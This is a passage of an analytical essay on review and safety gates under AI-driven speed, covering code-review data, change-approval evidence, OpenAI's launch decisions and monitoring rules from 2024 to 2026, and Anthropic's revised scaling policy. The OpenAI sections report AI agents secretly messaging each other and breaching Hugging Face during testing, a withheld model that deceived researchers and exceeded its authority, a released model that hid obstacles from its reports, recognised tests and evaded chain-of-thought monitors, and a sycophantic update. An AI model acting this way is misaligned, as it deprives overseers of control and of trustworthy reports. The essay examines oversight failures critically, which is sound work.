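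Review also became slower before it appeared to recover. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge, and this figure fell in early 2026. For pull requests that got a written human comment, the equivalent figure peaked near 114 hours and stayed around 73, above its earlier level of 63. The company had sped up by sending a smaller share of its changes through this slower review. Late in the study, it began to let some changes through on an AI review and automatic approval, so they no longer needed human review before merging.

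Evidence from open-source software is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this rate held steady from early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. People who run fleets of AI agents already got less review than others before such agents were in use, at about 50%, and their rate then fell below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests made by a person together with an AI closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members.

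### Three times the changes, eleven times the faults

An invented example shows how quickly a review team can fall behind. Suppose that reviewers have 1,800 minutes a day between them and divide the time equally, that 2% of changes are faulty, and that a reviewer who spends *t* minutes on a faulty change finds the fault with probability

detection = 1 − e^(−*t*/15)

Each extra minute then helps less than the one before. Fifteen minutes find 63% of faults, and thirty minutes find 86%.

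| Changes a day | Minutes for each | Faulty changes | Share missed | Faults that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 1.2 | 14% | 0.16 |
| 120 | 15 | 2.4 | 37% | 0.88 |
| 180 | 10 | 3.6 | 51% | 1.85 |

When the number of changes triples, about eleven times as many faults escape, because three times as many faults arrive and reviewers miss almost four times the share. The company goes from one escaped fault every six days to nearly two a day, even though its reviewers still review and approve every change.

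Hiring reviewers in proportion to the number of changes would not fully solve the problem. Three times as many reviewers would restore the 30 minutes per change, but three times as many faults would still escape. To keep escaped faults at 0.16 a day, reviewers would have to spend about 46 minutes on each change, which takes more than four and a half times the original hours. If changes grew to 3.1 times their original number and reviewers to 1.5 times, as He and colleagues measured, almost nine times as many faults would escape.

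The detection curve is made up, and the real one could be better or worse. A reviewer might need the first five minutes to understand what a change is for, and a ten-minute review would then catch fewer faults than the formula implies. The example also assumes that AI leaves the share of faulty changes at 2%.

Automated tests can catch faults before review, and a good risk score could direct reviewers to the changes that most need them. But if tests were the only remedy, they would have to catch 91% of the faults that now reach reviewers to bring the number that escape review at 180 changes a day back to 0.16.

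### What the flat revert rate means

At the company that He and colleagues studied, thinner review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. Developers opened more pull requests of every kind in the two weeks after merging AI-written work, but bug fixes did not increase significantly more than new features.

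These results do not show that human review kept working, because the researchers also found that people reviewed and commented on a falling share of changes. The merge rate is also hard to interpret when the approval process itself has changed.

The flat revert rate is better evidence on whether the decline did much harm. It is modest evidence against the view that reduced review quickly fills a product with serious faults. Human review may never have stopped many of these faults, as Microsoft's study of its own reviews suggested, or the AI reviewers may have caught them instead.

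But a revert rate can barely change even when the number of escaped faults changes a lot. Suppose the review team in the example reverts 2% of its changes for unrelated reasons, plus one third of those with an escaped fault. At 60 changes a day, 0.27% of changes carry an escaped fault, and at 180 changes a day, 1.03% do. The revert rate would rise only from 2.09% to 2.34%, so few people would notice that eleven times as many faults were escaping each day.

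Engineers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and AI makes new changes easy to write. He et al. estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Even if the revert rate stays flat, there are more reverts in total when the number of changes has tripled.

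He and colleagues say their measures miss defects, incidents and long-term maintenance costs, so they can't rule out hidden faults or gradual damage. Developers chose for themselves when to adopt AI, and the label marking a pull request as AI-written may favour safer changes. The company was also an unusually keen adopter, so the researchers treat its productivity gains as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

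Incident records would be more informative, and the available figures look worse. Entrepreneur's *AI Is Accelerating Software Development* cites two years of Faros AI data on about 22,000 developers. The probability of a production incident per merged change more than tripled, and pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%. This sample is much larger, but Faros AI sells software for measuring engineering work, so it benefits when companies worry about this problem. The increases also don't show that AI was the cause.

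### Looking for something rare

Even reviewers with enough time may miss faults because faults are rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the searches contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

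Other researchers have found the same effect in tasks such as reading mammograms and spotting road hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and American airport screeners, so training doesn't remove it. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how, when targets are rare, people become less willing to report one, decide sooner that nothing is there, and look at fewer objects before they stop. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers a newer explanation, that people's attention drifts away from the task.

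Most of the obvious remedies for missing rare targets have failed. Wolfe's team tried seven, including having people search in pairs and making them answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one increased detection, and it also produced more false alarms. It mixed in bursts of searches with frequent targets and told people how they had done.

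Code review resembles this task in some ways. At ING, 2.4% of changes caused a serious incident, which is close to the rates in the experiments. Reviewers, like screeners, decide for themselves when they have looked long enough. A reviewer who has approved forty harmless changes in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

Code review is too different from image search to apply the 7% and 30% figures to it. Finding a fault in code takes reasoning about what the program will do, not just spotting a shape. Reviewers can also run the code or question its author. Because they look for confusing names and missing tests as well as serious faults, they find something to comment on fairly often, which may keep them alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* suggests that part of the effect in some experiments comes from a habit of quickly pressing the "nothing there" button.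 Clicking "approve" could become a similar habit, but none of these studies tests that in code review. The results make it plausible that code reviewers miss a larger share of faults when faults are rarer, but they don't show how much larger.

Automated checks make faults rarer among the changes people review, because they remove the obvious ones first. An increase in the number of changes from AI doesn't by itself have this effect. We shouldn't assume that reviewers will find the remaining faults as reliably as they found the easy ones, but the checks can still reduce the number that escape. If tests removed three quarters of the faults in the example with 180 changes a day, only 0.9 a day would reach the reviewers. Even if the reviewers missed all of them, fewer faults would escape than the 1.85 a day that escape without the tests.

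A company could directly estimate how often its reviewers catch faults by planting known faults in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers find, as long as it blocks those changes from merging. Revert rates do not provide a direct estimate.

### The case for fewer approvals

Many experienced engineers think adding human approval is the wrong response to risk. The main evidence comes from DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. It has studied external approval, in which a senior manager or a change advisory board from outside the team must approve a release.

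DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports no evidence that more formal external review was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of deployments that need immediate repair. Teams with such a process delivered more slowly. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, reached the same conclusion and added that these teams took longer to restore service after a failure.

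DORA also explains how approval could make releases riskier. When each approval takes a week, teams save up their changes and release them together. A large release can fail in more ways, and the cause of a failure is harder to find. Board members far from the work may not understand what a change will do. If the company responds to a failure by adding another approval, releases become even slower and larger.

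Jez Humble argues for speed in *Continuous Delivery Sounds Great, but Will It Work Here?*, an article about keeping software ready to release at any time. Humble says teams that work this way frequently deploy each version to a copy of the live environment and run comprehensive automated tests on it, so they find faults soon after making them. They also practise the release process so often that it becomes routine. He cites four years of data in which the best teams were both faster and more stable than others. He calls many traditional controls "theater", because their spreadsheets and meetings show that people followed the process without reducing the risk.

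Humble would keep some checks, and he accepts that traditional controls can work when people do them well. In one of his examples, the online marketplace Etsy separated its payment-card systems from everything else. A technical lead still approved each change to those systems, but the rest of the company could release without that approval. He also says that fast, safe delivery takes heavy investment in tests. Hewlett-Packard's printer software division spent three years on the change.

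*Implementing technology change*, a review by the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, analysed over a million changes that a sample of British financial firms made in 2019. Of these, 1.6% caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes, which generally get more scrutiny. Advisory boards had approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and some boards had rejected none all year. Emergency changes, which go through a faster process, caused new incidents 1.5% of the time, slightly less often than other changes.

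These figures are weaker evidence against the boards than they first appear. Major changes are more complex, so they might have failed even more often without the extra scrutiny. Since only 3.8% of them caused an incident, even a board with perfect foresight would have approved most of what it saw. Staff may also prepare better when they expect questions from a board. The low rate for emergency changes may partly reflect record-keeping, as the FCA notes that staff may already have had an incident open for the same problem. But a board that approves everything for a year is not working as a gate in the ordinary sense, and the FCA suggests that many boards act more like flight control, scheduling changes instead of assuring their quality.

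### What surveys cannot settle

Approval boards may prevent failures even though surveys find no correlation between boards and failure rates. Firms with riskier systems may be more likely to set up boards, and surveys struggle to rule this out. Suppose that only firms with risky systems have boards, which cut their failure rate by a third, from 6% to 4%. If firms with safer systems have no boards and also fail 4% of the time, a survey would find no correlation despite that reduction.

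Researchers can adjust only for the differences between firms that they have measured. DORA also relies on respondents' own accounts of their teams' performance, and someone who resents the approval process may judge its results harshly. Humble helped start the survey research that became DORA, so his argument and DORA's findings are not fully independent.

Other sources support parts of the case. *The New Change Management*, by the commercial research firm Forrester, also found no link between sending every change to a board and the failure rate, though effective change management went with much better availability. The FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases did better, as did firms with longer-established governance arrangements. Firms that used more DevOps, which joins development and operations and usually speeds up releases, had slightly higher failure rates, but the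 FCA drew no firm conclusion from that because it had asked only 23 firms for these figures.

The evidence against sending every change to a distant board is fairly good, but it doesn't show that a company can do without human review, because DORA recommends replacing the board with review by a colleague, supported by automated tests. At He and colleagues' company, a smaller share of changes was getting a colleague's review, and the typical change was getting larger. The case for speed depends on both colleague review and small changes, so as these became less common, more of the checking was left to the tests and the AI reviewers. AI reviewers don't get tired, but they may share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code, and researchers have only begun to evaluate them.

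### AI and failed deployments

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. Greater use of AI was associated with higher throughput, meaning more and faster releases, but also with more instability, which DORA measures by the change fail rate and the share of deployments that are unplanned repairs after an incident. The year before, greater use of AI had been associated with lower throughput, as RedMonk (2025) notes. The association with instability persisted.

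Google Cloud (2025) explains that AI speeds up development and exposes weaknesses later in the process, so more changes lead to instability unless a team has strong controls such as automated tests. More changes alone would raise the number of failures but not the share of deployments that fail. That share rises only if the changes get worse or the checks get weaker, and checks can weaken when reviewers are overstretched.

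The survey has the same weakness as DORA's work on approval boards. According to wording quoted by RedMonk, it estimates what two otherwise similar people would report if one used AI more. The heavier user would report more instability but also better code, which is odd if both reports are accurate. The survey also closed before the steepest rise in AI-written code at He and colleagues' company, which followed the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), a DORA report of May 2026 on the financial return from AI gives similar advice: AI will amplify the problems of organisations without mature platforms, clear workflows and strong reviews.

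### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon may have responded to outages by adding an approval step for AI-assisted changes. Its retail website failed several times in one week of March 2026, and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes a six-hour outage that blocked checkout and account access for millions of customers. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) carried a Financial Times report on an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which also drew on the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes.

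The new rule is unconfirmed. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it did not require such sign-off, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. Amazon knows its own rules, but it also uses and sells AI, so it has an interest in playing down AI's role.

A rule like the reported one would probably do little if it covered every AI-assisted change. By the end of He and colleagues' study, AI had written about 90% of pull requests, so at a similar company the rule would apply to nearly every change. If senior engineers supplied 600 of the 1,800 review minutes in the example, they would have just over three minutes for each of the 180 daily changes, enough to find 20% of the faults. They might find faults faster than their colleagues, but the rule would not give them more time to read. If the rule covered only the 18 changes a day that could do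 the most damage, they would have 33 minutes for each and find 89% of the faults in them.

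## OpenAI, 2024 to 2026: shortened tests, overruled warnings and a withheld model

A company can run out of time to test even a single change to an AI model if its leaders set the launch date before testing begins. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has faced this complaint since 2024. It has also published detailed accounts of two decisions, one in 2025 and one in 2026, to carry on after staff noticed a problem. In September 2026 it withheld a model it had planned to launch in October.

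### GPT-4o, May 2024: a week of safety tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks, such as whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, into one week. Employees told the paper that leaders had set the launch date in advance and that the safety team felt pressure to finish in time. They complained that invitations to a launch party had gone out before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on its safety process, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

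Both accounts could be accurate. A team can complete every test on its list in a week and still have no time to investigate a strange result or run a test that wasn't on it. A fixed date also raises the standard of proof for stopping. A company with a doubtful result can keep testing if it hasn't announced a date, but once it has, someone has to make the case for cancelling, much as Thiokol's engineers had to on the night before Challenger's launch.

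In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4, released in 2023. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and it still tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

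The reply is reasonable up to a point. Suppose testers have a 10% chance each week of finding a dangerous capability. They would find it 94% of the time in 26 weeks, 57% of the time in eight weeks and 10% of the time in one. If automation let them do five weeks' work in one, they would find it 41% of the time. That is a big improvement on 10%, but automation would have to make the search 26 times as fast to fully make up for cutting six months to a week.

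Automation also helps much more with some tests than with others. A computer can put thousands of known questions to a new model overnight, but it is less useful for finding capabilities that nobody has thought to look for. That may be why some of GPT-4's capabilities took two months to appear. A short test is therefore easier to defend for a small update to a familiar model than for a model that can do new things.

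The evidence on both sides is weak. The complaints came largely from anonymous sources, and OpenAI was defending its own product. GPT-4o's launch caused no known catastrophe, but, as at Rogers, one success is not much evidence that the next launch will be safe.

### GPT-4o, April 2025: good scores and uneasy testers

In the first year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. The update of 24 and 25 April 2025 made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

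The postmortem describes the checks that a new version had to go through, and only some of them could block a launch:

| Check | What it looked at | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations | mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | blocking |
| Frontier risk tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | severe harm, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, for the most advanced models | part of the safety evaluations |
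| Tests for deception and hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | the model's honesty and accuracy | mostly used to track progress |
| Offline evaluations | maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | advisory |
| Expert testing | how the model feels to experienced staff who talk to it at length | advisory |
| A/B test | ratings and usage among a small number of real users | advisory |

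OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and the checks that could block a launch were unlikely to catch it. Those checks tested mainly for deliberate misuse, but a sycophantic model can harm someone who is using it innocently. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but the company had not yet added their work to the launch process.

The decision therefore rested on the advisory checks, which gave conflicting results. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test than to the testers' doubts, and launched the new version.

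The good ratings were much weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also measured success partly by such ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would do well.

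OpenAI treated the good user ratings as a reason to set the expert testers' worries aside. The ratings should have counted for little, and if the fault was sycophancy, they could even have been a reason to worry more. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of updates have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has about a 12% chance of being faulty. Suppose also that the fault is sycophancy, and that users in A/B tests prefer 95% of sycophantic updates but only 80% of sound ones. A good A/B result then raises the chance of a fault from 12% to 14%.

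In OpenAI's defence, the testers could not say exactly what was wrong, and in the example their worry would be unfounded seven times out of eight. Cancelling every update that felt slightly odd would mean losing many good ones. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch by a few days, asked the testers for examples, and checked whether the new version agreed with bad ideas more often than the old one. At a 12% chance of a serious fault, a delay is worthwhile if the fault would do more than about eight times as much harm as the delay, provided that the extra test would reliably find it.

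OpenAI had tested the changes one at a time and found each beneficial, but it thinks the combination caused the problem. Its offline evaluations did cover the combined model, but they were not broad or deep enough to show the fault.

OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. That night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring the old model can't undo an impulsive decision that someone made after talking to the new one, so a fast rollback doesn't fully replace testing before release. Being able to undo a launch in a day is still a good argument for releasing models without months of testing, and OpenAI argues that real-world use reveals subtle problems that its tests miss.

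OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, poor reliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them perfectly and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testing, and let volunteers try some models first and give feedback. It had not announced the April update because it expected the changes to be subtle, but it concluded afterwards that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

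The sycophancy tests are a useful fix for this fault. The promise to block launches on qualitative evidence is more ambitious, because it could also stop faults that nobody has written a test for. But the lack of a test also makes the promise harder to keep. Without a pass mark that anyone can see the model has missed, a manager under deadline can always decide that a tester's unease isn't serious enough.

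### Summer 2026: an alert, and a run that continued

A gate before launch does not prevent harm that a model causes during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with some of its usual safeguards turned off. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

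OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August, which shows that staff had several chances to intervene:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages through an unapproved channel, and agents using the internet without permission | the significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
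| 27 June | a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation | on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | responders looking into an outage found that an internal service had a serious security breach | they took the service offline and began fixing the weaknesses they knew about |
| 7 July | the known weaknesses now had fixes | evaluations resumed |
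| 11–13 July | nobody at OpenAI knew that the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems | the evaluations continued |
| 19–20 July | a new alert led staff to connect the agents with the break-in | they stopped the evaluations |

Detection worked reasonably well on 27 June. The tool raised an alert, and the responders correctly traced the activity to its source. They also found that the agents were sharing messages, although most agents in these tests were meant to work alone. The gate still failed, because the staff who understood the alert let the run continue.

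OpenAI does not explain the advice. One plausible reason is that hacking evaluations are supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so once responders had traced the alert to one, they may have thought it needed no further explanation. But the evaluation explained only the suspicious traffic, not the unapproved cooperation, which nobody had designed into the test.

The late-May observation had a different problem, because the people who made it were not the ones who later had to decide whether to restart. On 5 July, the leaders in charge of the response did not realise how significant the agents' messages were, even though other staff had seen such messages twice. NASA had the same problem when Marshall's launch constraint never reached the programme manager in Houston.

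OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's shorter post for the public, says they "should have" and admits that weak escalation of early warnings contributed to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported more bluntly that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

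Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. The company did stop its evaluations about a week later and fixed what it had found, but the break-in happened within days of the restart. A pause helps only if people use it to find out what is wrong. If the responders had put together what staff saw in May and June, they would have had a better chance of recognising a problem with the models' behaviour as well as the service's security.

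### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

On 18 August, OpenAI announced new monitoring rules. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation.

Under the new rule, a run stops unless someone can show that it is safe to continue. This change of default is probably more valuable than the faster alerts. The June alert came two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face, so getting it half an hour earlier would have made no difference. The problem was that the run continued unless someone decided to stop it. A rule like the new one would have reversed the burden of proof on the night before Challenger's launch.

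The pause still depends on people. OpenAI's texts say only that staff are "expected" to pause the activity, although CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the incident, describes the pause as automatic. The company is building tools to end an evaluation if nobody answers an alert, and says its end goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. It is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. The restart rule matters as much as the alert, given what happened after 7 July.

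False alarms could weaken the rule. If the monitors sent 20 severe alerts a week and staff cleared 90% of them in time, staff would have to pause two runs a week, perhaps at great expense, and would soon be under pressure to clear alerts faster. The June responders might also have called their alert a false positive, since they had an innocent explanation for it. OpenAI could check whether staff clear alerts too readily by reopening a sample of cleared alerts, or by sending test alerts and counting how many lead to a pause.

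The monitors also have to cover the right work. OpenAI already had tools that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working on a task. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the break-in. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its most capable training runs, it also requires a separate type of monitor that examines the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. This adds roughly 20% to computing costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A company in a hurry will be tempted to trim an expense of that size.

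OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging but not very strong evidence, as with Rogers's new algorithm, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident.

Regulators' gates may have the same gap as OpenAI's. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models only once those models are on the market. The research model behind most of this break-in was never put on the market.

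OpenAI also paused one type of training for two weeks on models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. The article quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that AI safety is "more important than any company's momentum". Even under the new rules, another model escaped its test environment, and in late September the company paused training of its most capable models.

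### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026: a launch called off

Altman's claim soon faced a commercial test. OpenAI had launched its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at the start of September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra seemed likely to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it reportedly tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

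OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, according to Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*. Saachi Jain, who is responsible for the company's safety systems, said that the model was better than earlier ones in some respects but fell short in staying within its scope and authorisation and in how it told users about its work. etnet's *【ＡＩ】OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026) reports Jain as saying that the model had gone backwards in both areas.

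Both faults are in the model's own behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI's blocking checks mostly covered misuse by malicious people, but after the sycophancy episode the company promised to treat behavioural faults as reasons to block a launch. It did so this time, even though the model was more capable and the launch was only weeks away. The decision is the best evidence so far that the promise had some effect.

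It is less clear that the check was strictly blocking. *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026), from the partisan American outlet The Blaze, quotes Jain as saying that in safety and alignment "there's always a trade-off". This sounds more like a judgement that the faults outweighed the improvements than a fixed pass mark. Such a judgement can be right, but the same people might decide differently under greater pressure.

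OpenAI was under pressure to launch because it was competing with Anthropic and Google for business customers. Its staff were also tired. etnet reports that an OpenAI employee who works on agent security described the previous few months as "hell" for the safety team and said he had missed his sister's wedding. The code review figures suggest that overworked reviewers tend to let more through, so the team deserves credit for not letting this model through.

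But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. It had just paused training because of an escape, and state attorneys general were already investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority could have been very expensive if the model had then attacked a customer. Withholding one model also costs much less than withholding a whole series, and OpenAI still had others to sell. Its list of releases shows that it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence", on 29 September, the day after it confirmed the cancellation. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October.

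One held launch is also limited evidence of how reliably OpenAI stops launches. By the arithmetic used for Rogers, a single success rules out only a stopping power below 5%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI may have held back other models that never had a public launch date, which would make its real record better than its public one.

### GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access. The company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public for the first time, so it would have been an awkward month for OpenAI to have no new top model. Competitors were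 also releasing models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup based on the companies' announcements, lists a new flagship from Anthropic on 9 November and new Google models on 10, 12 and 18 November.

The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the document in which the company reports its safety tests. According to the summary, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its makers and users intend, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The system card covers these omissions in a separate section headed "Blocker Deception".

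One of OpenAI's two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was that the model reported poorly on its own work. GPT-6.2, which OpenAI did release, was worse in a closely related way than GPT-6, the model already on sale. This doesn't show that OpenAI lowered its standard, because GPT-6.2 could still be much better than GPT-6.1, and the fault might be rare or minor. But Jain's public statements gave no threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed.

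Comparing each model with the one before misses any fault that both share, as Google's canary analysis does. The Blaze reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment and found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It built and tested an attack in 38.8% of runs, over four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra as its baseline, a later model could match it and still take unauthorised actions. Small declines could also add up, since each released model might become the baseline for the next, as each accepted O-ring result did at NASA.

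The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, so its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave for customers. thezvi argues that similar scores for the two models therefore mean that OpenAI is losing ground. That may be too strong, because a model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently.

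GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI's new alert rules depend partly on that monitoring, so staff may have no alert to clear when the monitor misses something. Monitors that also look at the model's actions can still catch some of what its written reasoning leaves out. OpenAI would need to measure how much they catch with each new model, because a pause rule that worked well for GPT-6 could become a formality for its successors without anyone changing the rule.

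## Anthropic and OpenAI: safety rules revised under competition

OpenAI published no threshold for its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, although both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have frameworks that set safety thresholds in advance. Each company can rewrite its own framework, so a model that would have needed a waiver under the old rule may comply with the new one.

### How a capability threshold works

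A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI laboratory must add safeguards. In Anthropic's early policy, the gate worked in four steps:

1. The policy names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with a basic science education to make a biological weapon.
2. Staff test new models to find out whether they have that ability or are close to it.
3. If a model has it, the company must add stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work).
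4. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company must delay the model.

A company can weaken this gate by raising the threshold, testing less often, requiring less protection or dropping the delay. Anthropic has done all four since 2023, sometimes for good reasons.

Amending a rule has some advantages over waiving it. A board usually has to approve an amendment, and outsiders can read the new text, whereas a single manager could waive the launch constraint on Challenger's boosters without telling headquarters. But a waiver covers only one release and records that the release failed the rule, while an amendment stays in force and leaves no waivers for an auditor to count.

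### Anthropic's pledge and its first revisions

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for them. The policy grouped these requirements into AI Safety Levels. ASL-3 was the first major step up from Anthropic's existing safeguards, and the policy left the later levels largely undefined.

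The promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes how it widened. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version of the policy, it could lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. It would then have to press the US government for regulation.

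That second version took effect on 15 October 2024. In the policy's public change log, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses that it disclosed the same day:

| Lapse | Response |
|---|---|
| Staff finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | extended the interval to six months |
| Staff replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy without amending the policy | clarified the policy |
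| Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability | began tracking these gaps |
| Tests in one area were not designed to show the required safety margin below a threshold | replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates |

Anthropic judged that all four cases posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for disclosing them, since outsiders would probably never have learned that a test was three days late. But in three of the four, its response included changing or clarifying the rule.

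The longer interval raises the average wait between a dangerous ability appearing, if it appears at a random time, and the next scheduled test from six weeks to three months. A separate trigger, based on how much the model has grown, can bring the test forward. Anthropic said that the shorter interval had forced staff to test often instead of improving the tests. That is a reasonable argument for the change, but the missed deadline alone would have justified only a grace period of a few days.

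In the same version, Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research and downgraded its threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. Reaching the downgraded threshold would lead to more tests but would no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards.

### Two changes before ASL-3

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025. It had loosened two related rules in the previous eight weeks.

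On 31 March Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It said that dangerous abilities do not divide neatly into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

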